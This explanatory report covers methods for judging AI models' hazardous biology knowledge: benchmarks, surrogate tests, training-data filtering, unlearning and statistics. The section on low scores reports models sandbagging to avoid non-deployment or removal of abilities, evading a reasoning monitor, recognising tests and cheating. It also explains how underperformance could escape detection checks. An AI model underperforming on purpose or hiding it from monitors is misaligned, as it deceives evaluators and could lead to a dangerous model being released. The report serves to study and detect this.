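VCT scores have risen quickly. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, about twice the expert virologists' average, and beat 94% of the experts on matching sets of questions. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested a year later beat all the experts. Epoch AI thinks beating experts on VCT makes it more plausible that a model could help amateurs, but is wary of drawing that conclusion from any written test of this kind.

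The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark is based on a plan of the whole route to an attack, including tasks that have little to do with biology. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divide the route into categories, elements and tasks, and write questions for each task. The benchmark names real pathogens, but it is less dangerous to share because it has no answer key. In a trial, experts gave an unnamed open-source model an average of 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but 4.8 for completeness. The average danger rating was 3.4 out of 10.

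At the lower threshold, 88% of answers were accurate enough to cause concern, but only 18% were dangerous enough, so a surrogate that measured only accuracy would miss most of what made the dangerous answers different. Harmless questions can't have a meaningful danger rating, so the evaluator would have to predict danger from accuracy and completeness and check the prediction against experts' ratings.

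### A nearly ready-made pair

Two other SecureBio tests come close to the design an evaluator would need. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on viruses whose possible misuse especially concerned a panel of experts. SecureBio modelled both on VCT. VCT falls somewhere between them because it covers virology methods with possible harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material.

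| SecureBio test | Subject | Score of the pre-release GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Ordinary laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods with possible harmful uses | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on high-concern viruses | 64.7% |

The model did best on the most dangerous subject. An evaluator who assumed that the first and last scores would be equal would have underestimated the hazardous one by 8.5 points. The gap may partly reflect the choice of questions. If each test had about as many questions as VCT, the gap would be a little over two standard errors. If the gap is real but about the same for every model, the evaluator could correct for it by adding it to the prediction. It would be a more serious problem if it varied from model to model.

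Testing one model isn't enough to tell which is the case. SecureBio is well placed to find out, because it has tested models from nine companies over more than three years. It says its public dashboard uses the same procedure and settings for all of them. But refusals limit the usable data. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on the harmless test and over 90% of those on the hazardous one, so its scores come from different parts of the two tests, and the questions it answered may be easier than the rest.

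The dashboard also combines biology tests into a single Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The index is convenient for following overall progress, but an evaluator needs the separate scores to validate a surrogate, because combining them hides any difference between harmless and hazardous knowledge.

Even a good pair may stop working as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to existing tests and found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. If the surrogates are too easy, leading models will all score close to 100% on them while their scores on the hazardous questions continue to rise. The evaluator then has to write harder surrogates and validate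 them again.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the development of both VCT and the bacterial benchmark, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. Industry support can affect confidence in the results even if both tests are sound, which is a reason to have someone without industry funding run the validation.

### Models with missing knowledge

The strongest evidence against surrogates comes from experiments in which developers deliberately separated general ability from hazardous knowledge. A language model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, an initial stage of training on a huge collection of text. If a developer filters out documents on a dangerous subject before this stage and the model still learns everything else, it will do well on harmless surrogates and badly on the hazardous test.

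O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or roughly 8% of the documents. They kept the total amount of training the same so that the filtered models wouldn't simply learn less. They then tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, and separately on the 868 that remained after they removed every question that three other models had all guessed correctly from the answer options alone.

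| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | Harder-to-guess questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the stronger filter removed almost half of the score above chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A surrogate based on those abilities would have predicted about 53% for both the unfiltered and the filtered model, which is 13 points too high for the filtered one.

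Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used an AI classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, losing a third of its margin above chance. Its scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly, even on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, the most obvious source of surrogates. Those surrogates would have missed a drop of only about 3 points, but the model knew little about the hazardous topics to begin with.

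The largest effect comes from an experiment on a harmless subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They removed individual *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads, rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one in the style of the USMLE. It did about as well as an unfiltered model on biology and other subjects.

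They also calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model using about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, with the unfiltered model needing about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which weakens the case for surrogates, because leading commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. The model also lost medicine but kept biology, although the two subjects are about as closely related as most surrogates and their hazardous counterparts.

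Researchers are also trying other methods. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that knowledge of one subject collects in a part that the developer can remove. The experiments removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles from models with at most 254 million parameters, which were too small for a meaningful result on WMDP. *DETER* (2026) tests whether a developer can use the dangerous text during pretraining to make the model harder to train on that subject later. Each new method is another way that scores on harmless and hazardous questions could diverge.

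Developers already use some of these methods. Rathi and Radford say most leading developers do at least basic filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the training data of an open-weight model, with particular attention to hazardous biology. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

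A company's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks dangerous knowledge. In Anthropic's experiment, a two-stage filter slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous test, although one of the filter's two classifiers had done best in earlier tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists difficulties including high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the data. The only way to find out whether a particular filter worked is to run the hazardous test.

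### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also try to suppress hazardous knowledge in a finished model, a process called *unlearning*. The score predicted from surrogate questions may then be closer to what the model could do than its actual score on the hazardous questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which changes a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. It lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did, but the protection quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on research papers about biological threats.

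Suppose a surrogate predicts a score of 53% on the hazardous questions, and the actual score is 30%. If the developer filtered the training data, the model may lack the knowledge. If the developer used unlearning, the knowledge may still be there, and someone with the model's weights might recover it with little effort. The evaluator can't distinguish between these cases using the surrogate, but the 23-point gap is a reason to ask what the developer did.

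Filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore score closer to the surrogate's prediction than it does from memory. The researchers add that in such cases a person could often use the search tool directly, so the model might not add much help.

### Setting an upper limit

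Defenders of surrogates can reply that all these examples involve special treatment. In an ordinary model, hazardous knowledge usually grows along with other knowledge, because both come from the same kind of training. If a developer filters the data, the surrogate will predict a hazardous score that is too high, which could cause a false alarm but wouldn't hide a danger. On this view, surrogates can set an upper limit on the hazardous score even if they can't estimate it accurately.

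The argument is reasonable for weak models. In the worked example, a model that scored below 45% on the surrogates would probably be below the danger threshold, and filtering would only make that more likely. An evaluator with hundreds of small open-weight models to check could use surrogates to decide which ones need the full hazardous test, which would save expert time and expose fewer secret questions.

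A harmless surrogate test is much less helpful for the models that cause the most concern. The pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's harmless molecular biology test, and a high surrogate score can't show that a model is safe. A developer that had successfully filtered its data would need a result from the hazardous test to show that its model was safer than the surrogate score suggested.

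The limit also fails if a developer adds specialised knowledge. A company might train a model on thousands of virology papers to help with vaccine research. The model's score on hazardous questions could rise sharply while its score on general laboratory questions barely changed, so the surrogate questions would make it look safer than it was. The same could happen if somebody downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on dangerous material. The evaluator should therefore ask what the developer added to the training data as well as what it removed, and should not apply the limit to versions that other people have modified.

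An evaluator that has run both tests can warn readers about exceptions by publishing each model's surrogate score and saying whether its hazardous score was inside the predicted range. But in the worked example, that range extends at least 22 points either side of the prediction, so a 13-point drop like the one O'Brien and colleagues measured could easily go unnoticed. To detect a drop of that size about 80% of the time, the evaluator would need a correlation of about 0.95 and far more than 12 models. Until it has both, it should publish the surrogates as examples of its format and question writing, and tell readers not to use them to estimate the secret score.

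## When a low score does not mean low ability

Someone who could pass a medical licensing exam has no reason to fail it on purpose, so exam programmes aim their security at people who score higher than they should. In a hazard evaluation, the developer can have a reason to want a low score, because a high one may force it to delay a release or add safeguards that irritate paying customers. Leaked questions usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, but a falsely low score can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

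A developer often has little reason to try for a high score on a secret test, and outsiders can't see how hard it tried. Some developers do disclose bad news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. Developers can benefit from such disclosures, because a reputation for candour is valuable and customers can use the same skills to defend their systems.

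### Four causes of a low score

A model that could answer 80 of 100 hazardous questions might answer only 45 for any of these reasons.

| Cause | What happens | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines questions because its developer trained it to | Run a version trained not to refuse |
| Weak elicitation | The tester uses poor prompts, too few tools or too few attempts | Put in more work and see whether the score rises |
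| Sandbagging | The model deliberately gives worse answers than it could | Train it briefly on correct answers |
| Test recognition | The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | Disguise some questions as ordinary work |

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The causes of a low score can overlap. For example, a model that recognises a hazard test may sandbag (deliberately underperform) or just answer more cautiously than usual.

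A developer can train a model to fail on purpose, but can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous skill may only hide it. Training a model not to refuse may have a similar effect if the model gives poor answers instead of refusing openly.

### People who don't try

Low effort also lowers exam scores. A NAEP pupil who guesses every answer loses nothing, because nobody gets an individual score. If pupils would normally average 60% on four-option questions but a tenth of them guess every answer, the average falls to 56.5%. NAEP can still follow the trend fairly well if the share of guessers stays the same from year to year. But a hazard evaluator must compare a score with a fixed threshold, so even a constant shortfall can lead to the wrong decision.

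USMLE says it can restrict a candidate's access if their performance raises concerns about their readiness or motivation to pass. Candidates who meet its criteria for "anomalous performance" can't take the exam for 12 months. USMLE doesn't reveal which analyses it uses, and it allows no appeal because it considers the decision objective. It keeps this rule separate from its policies on score validity. It doesn't explain why anyone would sit an exam without wanting to pass, but one possible reason is to memorise the questions.

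An AI evaluator shouldn't copy this penalty, because a developer whose model scored suspiciously low might welcome a year without tests. It would be better to treat the model as above the danger threshold until the evaluator has a credible score. The developer would then have a reason to help the evaluator find out what the model can really do.

Neuropsychologists face a problem much closer to the AI evaluator's, since a patient may exaggerate memory loss to win compensation. In one kind of test for feigned impairment, the patient looks at a series of pictures, then sees pairs of pictures and picks the one in each pair that was in the series. A patient who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing. One who gets far fewer than half right has probably recognised the correct pictures and avoided them.

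### Scoring below chance

The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 12 is three standard deviations below the average for guessing. A guesser would score that low only about once in a thousand tests, so the score suggests that the test-taker knew many of the answers and avoided them.

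The method works best when each question has few answer options. The next table shows results for a test-taker who knows the answers to 30 of the 100 questions, deliberately gets those wrong and guesses the rest.

| Options per question | Average score from guessing | This person's average score | Standard deviations below guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
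| 10 | 10 | 7 | 1.0 |

But a test-taker that aims for 25 on the four-option test will escape detection, because its total will look like that of someone who knows nothing. It can answer 25 questions correctly and 75 wrongly, or choose letters at random. A sandbagging model doesn't need to score that low. If stronger safeguards apply from 60%, a model that could score 80% only has to score 59%.

A score well below chance is therefore strong evidence of deliberate failure, but scoring above chance does not show that the test-taker was honest. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake impairment, so clinicians combine several tests. Before concluding that a model failed on purpose, an AI evaluator should also rule out simple mistakes, such as scoring software that shifts the answer key by one letter and gives a model with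 every answer right a score of zero.

Cacioli tried the method on three small open-weight models, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject when told to underperform. The lowest score was 15.6%, while guessing would give about 10%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. But when Cacioli told those two to pick the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as 2.4%, so they were able to avoid correct answers.

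The third model, Llama-3-8B, followed the instruction to underperform by favouring the letters E and F. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved the answers to different letters, but the model still chose E about half the time. It got 72% right when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. Counting how often a model picks each letter takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals. So far this check has worked on only one small model, and a more capable one could easily spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

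### How often models sandbag

Much of the evidence for sandbagging comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model to underperform or give it a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one early experiment in which researchers told a model that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having abilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. The goals the testers gave the model strongly affected how deceptive it was.

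When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform deliberately on WMDP, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the test for below-chance scores would have missed the underperformance.

OpenAI also had another AI system read the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models were told to avoid detection as well, this monitor caught nearly all of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was told to sandbag, the experiment doesn't show how often it would do so without instructions.

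Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the company monitored the model's normal internal use for sandbagging and found none. This is reassuring about obvious sandbagging, but the monitoring may have missed subtler cases, because Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected.

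### How often models recognise a test

GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. For GPT-5.5, the rate at the high setting was 27.7%. The rates don't rise steadily from one model to the next. In an earlier round, reported by the news site Forkast, Apollo found test recognition in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The rate probably depends a good deal on the test, since GPT-5.5's results differed so much between the two rounds.

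More realistic tests seem harder to recognise. When OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulated environment, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The true rate may be higher, because Astra sometimes writes down very little of its reasoning.

Anthropic has also examined models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that awareness of a test affected a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic reported that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, recognised tests more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behaviour.

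In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

This experiment measured cheating, not hazardous knowledge. A model that recognises a hazard test might hold back, but it might also try harder than it would for an ordinary user. OpenAI suggests treating a test that a model has recognised much like one that appeared in its training data. The score may still be correct, but the evaluator needs other evidence before relying on it.

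### Dealing with refusals and weak elicitation

If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, its score depends on how the evaluator treats the refusals. Counting them as wrong gives 50%, leaving them out gives 71%, and counting them as correct gives 80%. For its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit on ability. Scores can then rise because a model refuses more, which can make trends misleading. Astra refused more questions than earlier models on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than greater ability. Evaluators should report the number of refusals separately.

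It is better to test a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of its models without safeguards, and outside testers may get versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. The evaluator should first give the helpful-only version and the normal one the same harmless questions. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, its score on hazardous questions may also be too low. Someone should also read a sample of its answers to the hazardous questions, because the model may be refusing when it gives a vague or incomplete answer.

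Weak elicitation can be harder to notice, because a poorly prompted model may look like a weak one. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a network of ten members, including the US, Japan and the EU, agrees that testers should report what elicitation they did for each evaluation. The network hasn't settled how much information evaluators should share publicly.

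A useful statement would list the prompts and tools the testers tried, the number of attempts per task, any extra training and the hours of staff time. The number of attempts can make a big difference because a model that completes a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

The evaluator should also report the score after each round of improvement. If the scores were 40%, 52%, 57% and 58%, another round probably wouldn't add much, but if they were 40%, 52% and 64%, the testers stopped too soon.

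### Looking for inconsistent results

A weak test-taker usually does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. If a strong test-taker deliberately gets questions wrong at random, its accuracy varies less with difficulty. The following figures come from the two-parameter item response model, with a discrimination of 1 and equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions (difficulties of −2, 0 and 2).

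| Test-taker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model (ability 0) | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Strong model (ability 3) | 99% | 95% | 73% | 89% |
| Strong model that spoils 44% of its correct answers | 56% | 53% | 41% | 50% |

Although the average model and the sandbagging one have the same total score, the average model should get about 6 of 50 hard items right and the sandbagger about 20, a difference of six standard deviations. The evaluator needs to know how hard the items are for models, because relying on human ratings could make an honest model's results look suspicious.

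A model can defeat this check by copying the answers of a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues tested this in a game between two teams. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other had 160 person-hours to find them. The second team caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models, partly because the first team had trained them to have odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives. Sandbaggers were harder to detect when the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's actual answers.

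Evaluators can also compare the finished model with its earlier checkpoints. If a model's scores on hazardous questions rise from 35% to 48% to 61% during training and then fall to 44% in the final version, while its general ability doesn't fall, something in the last stage has probably suppressed the answers. The cause could be refusal training, an attempt to remove knowledge, or sandbagging. This comparison can't reveal a model that underperformed at every checkpoint, and evaluators depend on the developer to supply genuine checkpoints.

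Another check is to give a model the same harmless questions with and without a note saying that each one belongs to a dangerous-capability test. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes this design for models instructed to underperform secretly on such tests. If a model scored 80% on 200 questions without the note and 65% with it, the gap would be more than three standard errors. An evaluator could run this check without exposing any hazardous questions, but the note might not affect a model that can detect that the questions are harmless.

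### Training the model on a correct answer

In a second round of the game, Taylor and colleagues let the detecting team train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. But a hazard evaluator mainly needs to know how dangerous a model can be, so they can use the higher score whatever caused the increase.

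The method requires the ability to train the model, which developers rarely give outsiders. The demonstration also has to come from a test on which the model is sandbagging. Training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging didn't work, so training on a harmless surrogate might not elicit hazardous answers. If the training happens on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to reveal at least one secret question and its answer. Losing one question from a bank of 300 is worth it for a more credible score.

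This approach might not work as well on other models. Taylor and colleagues trained their two sandbaggers to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. They caution that such models may be easier to fix than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. Both sandbaggers also came from the same base model. An evaluator that sees no improvement after training should still run the other checks.

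### Whether samples give the test away

Exam candidates know when they are taking an exam, which does no harm because they want to do well. Exam programmes can therefore publish samples without worrying that candidates will recognise the real questions. An AI model, however, could use published samples to recognise the real test and might then deliberately score below its ability. Evaluators have to weigh this risk against the samples' value in explaining the test and exposing mistakes.

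Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter on how developers respond to tests, distinguishes a set of secret questions from the process that generates them. A developer that never sees a secret question can still prepare a model for the kind of question the process produces. Released samples make this easier by showing the usual length, wording and answer format, which also helps a developer that wants its model to fail. The samples may also end up in training data, and a model trained on them could learn to distinguish the test from ordinary requests. It might then fail the test but help a real user who asked the same thing in different words.

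Readers learn more about a test from samples that closely resemble its secret questions, but such samples also make the test easier to recognise. AILuminate's practice prompts, for example, come from the same pool as its secret ones, so they are very useful for recognising the official test. Surrogate questions in a different style would not help as much with recognising the test, but readers would also learn less about it from them.

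Keeping every sample question secret would protect the test only a little, because a few hundred multiple-choice virology questions sent from one account in an afternoon are obviously a test. It therefore makes sense to publish a few samples, preferably after the test, and to remove any standard phrases that would identify the secret questions. A few are enough to show the format, and more would mostly help people who want to imitate or recognise the test.

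The evaluator can also rewrite some secret questions to look like requests from ordinary users. It should first compare the difficulty of the two versions on older models. If a model then scores 60% on 200 questions in the usual format and 75% on 200 disguised ones, it may be deliberately underperforming when it recognises the test. This gap would be especially suspicious because realistic wording made questions harder in RAND's tests. The evaluator shouldn't publish samples of the disguised questions, since they would reveal how to recognise the rest.

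## Publishing statistics about a test nobody can read

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish statistics on how they performed. Exam programmes have long done this, and outsiders use the statistics to judge the tests without seeing them.

### What exam programmes disclose

NAEP publishes the most detail. NCES's *Technical Documentation* explains how the programme samples pupils, runs the sessions, marks the answers and turns them into scores. NCES also publishes item response theory parameters for individual items. Its table for the 2022 mathematics survey lists items from 14 blocks, with each item's code, position in the block and parameters. For example, item M407001 was 15th in block M11 and had a discrimination of 2.212, a difficulty of 2.305 and a guessing parameter of 0.255.

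The guessing parameter is the chance that a very weak pupil gets the item right. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has about a 63% chance, halfway between 0.255 and 1. Discrimination usually runs from 0 to 2 and difficulty from −3 to 3, according to NCES's *NAEP Assessment IRT Parameters*. So a reader who hasn't seen the question or the answer can tell that this item is hard and separates strong pupils from very strong ones unusually well.

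NCES also keeps a public record of items that didn't work. Its *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments* says that statisticians rarely delete an item, but would delete one that strong pupils got wrong more often than weak pupils. They can also merge related items, combine scoring categories, or treat an item as two different ones if pupils responded to it differently in different years. The page also says that NCES decided not to report its 2017 writing results for grades 4 and 8 because early analyses had found factors that might have distorted them.

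Tables such as NCES's *Treatment of Items in the Scaling of the 2022/2023 Mathematics Long-Term Trend* list the individual decisions. In 2023, NCES dropped six items from the scale for 13-year-olds. It dropped four because they fitted the statistical model poorly, one after a panel reviewed differences between groups of pupils, and one after NCES's own review. On the 2022 test for 9-year-olds, NCES merged two items because pupils' answers to one depended on their answers to the other.

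A hazard evaluator should keep the same kind of record, because dropping a few questions can change a decision. Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 questions right and stronger safeguards apply from 60%. If the evaluator then drops six questions the model got right, the score becomes 56 out of 94, or 59.6%. There may be good reasons to drop all six, but readers should know about the change and the original score.

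Outsiders use these figures. The software package *IRT Parameters for the National Assessment of Education Progress* collects item statistics from 1990 to 2015 and the record of deletions and other adjustments, so that researchers can turn pupils' answers into scores themselves.

The SAT manual has more about individual scores. College Board simulated students of known ability and found a typical error of about 19 points in reading and writing and 21 in mathematics, on scales from 200 to 800. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 28 points. In each section, about 95% of the simulated students scored on the correct side of the college-readiness benchmark.

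College Board published an analysis of how a student might game the test. Strong students would score slightly too high if they could take the easier second module, so one might deliberately miss questions in the first module to get it. In the simulation, a student who did this in mathematics and then answered every question in the easier module correctly would get 580 at most, so a strong student would lower their score by trying it. A hazard evaluator could publish a similar analysis of how far a model could lower its score before the checks for sandbagging were likely to detect this.

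Some reports also give statistics for individual test forms. EdSight's *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report*, which covers 37,688 Connecticut students in spring 2019, gives reliability and measurement error for each form that at least 100 of the state's students took. NBME's list of published research on the USMLE includes a study of group differences on Step 1 items and another on whether Step 3 scores are related to later disciplinary action.

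The testing profession's joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* encourage this openness. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as saying that test makers should have people review the items, try the items on a representative sample, and show that scores are precise enough for the decisions that depend on them. A programme that reports a single total should also have evidence that its items measure the same thing. The paper, in April 2026, cited the 2014 edition.

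### How precise a score is

If a model answers 60 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. This is too wide for many decisions. A model that would get 65% in the long run has about a one in eight chance of scoring below 60% on such a test.

Related questions make the score less precise. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and each group is about one laboratory scenario. A model that misunderstands the scenario will probably get several of the five wrong. If the correlation between answers in the same group is 0.3, the variance of the score increases by a factor of

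1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The standard error rises to 4.9 × √2.2, or 7.3 points, and the interval widens to 46–74%. The test is now only as informative as about 45 unrelated questions. An evaluator who publishes the number of questions should therefore also publish the number of groups.

A model's score varies partly because it may answer the same question differently each time, and partly because another set of questions might suit it better or worse. Repeating the test with the same questions reduces only the first kind of variation. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls performance on the actual questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

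To see the size of the difference, suppose again that the 100 questions are unrelated. The variance for one answer is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Suppose 0.16 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.08 from the model's inconsistency.

| What the standard error describes | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score on these 100 questions | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Score on all questions of this kind | 4.9 points | 4.1 points |
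| Mistaken method: treating 1,000 answers as 1,000 different questions | – | 1.5 points |

The second row is usually the right one for a hazard test, because a person planning an attack won't ask the evaluator's exact questions. Even this figure is valid only if the questions are a fair sample of what such a person would ask, and no formula can check that.

Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. NIST found that models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks but answered individual questions more consistently on one set than on the other. A novice seeking hazardous information may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a model that is right every time on 60% of questions could be more useful to them than one that is right 60% of the time on every question. An evaluator can report the share of questions the model got right in all ten runs without revealing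 the questions.

Tuning the prompts uses up questions too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and calculating the reported score from the other 20–30%. This prevents testers from fitting their prompts to the scored questions. With a secret bank of 300, though, the reported score would come from only 60 to 90 questions, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of 5.2 to 6.3 points. A hazard evaluator could instead tune on retired questions and save the rest for scoring.

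### Whether the scores predict anything

A precise score may still be a poor predictor of what happens outside the test. Exam programmes can check how well their scores predict later results, because students go on to get grades and doctors go on to treat patients. The SAT manual includes a pilot study comparing digital scores with college results, and Truong and colleagues cite College Board research that follows students' grades for four years. If the correlation between scores and grades were 0.5, scores would account for only a quarter of the variation in grades, but colleges could still find them useful.

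The evidence for the USMLE concerns more serious outcomes. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023) describes 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019, for five conditions including heart failure and heart attack. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) says the patients of doctors with higher scores were less likely to die in hospital and went home sooner. The research covered more than 1,750 doctors.

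Doctors' exam scores can't be very strongly related to patient deaths, because most of what determines whether a patient survives has nothing to do with the doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality* attributes 5% of the variability in the likelihood of death to doctors and 12% to hospitals. If doctors account for only 5%, the correlation between their scores and the likelihood of death can't be much above √0.05, or about 0.22, even if the exam measured everything that matters about a doctor.

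A small effect can still save lives. Suppose 4.0% of patients die under one group of doctors and 3.8% under another whose patients are equally ill. Over 200,000 hospital stays, that is a difference of 400 deaths. But such a small difference could have another cause, for example if doctors with high scores tend to get jobs at better hospitals. The 2023 research came from NBME, which develops the exam. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), from a critic of medical testing, goes through its objections in 44 minutes.

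Hazard evaluators have no such outcomes to study. Nobody can give models with different scores to would-be attackers and count the attacks. Waiting for real attacks wouldn't work either, even if it were acceptable. Suppose a new model doubles the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of going ten years without one falls only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence about whether the model was dangerous.

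### What trials with novices can add

A *human uplift study* measures something closer to the outcome than a written test. Researchers give some people access to a model and others only the usual tools, such as an internet search, and compare how well the two groups do a task. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large enough difference is good evidence that the model helped. A benchmark score can't show this, because a model may be able to answer a question that the user doesn't think to ask, or give good advice that the user fails to follow.

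Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial with Claude Opus 4 measured how good people's plans were. Planning is closer to a real attack than answering virology questions is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls such tests potentially very valuable, but warns that their value may be limited if outsiders can't examine the methods.

Trials that measure practical success need many people when success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with an internet search, and using a model raises that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. A trial with 50 in each would probably find no significant difference, and a developer could then present a doubling of the success rate as no effect. Researchers who find no significant difference should therefore report the largest effect their data can't rule out.

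Trials also leave out much of what matters in an attack. Participants can write a plan or practise on harmless organisms, but researchers can't ask them to make a weapon. Volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker, and a trial lasting a few weeks can't show what someone could do in a year. Results from novices are weak evidence about trained biologists, who might need the model's help with only one step. A trial can take months, so developers may have released stronger models by the time the results appear.

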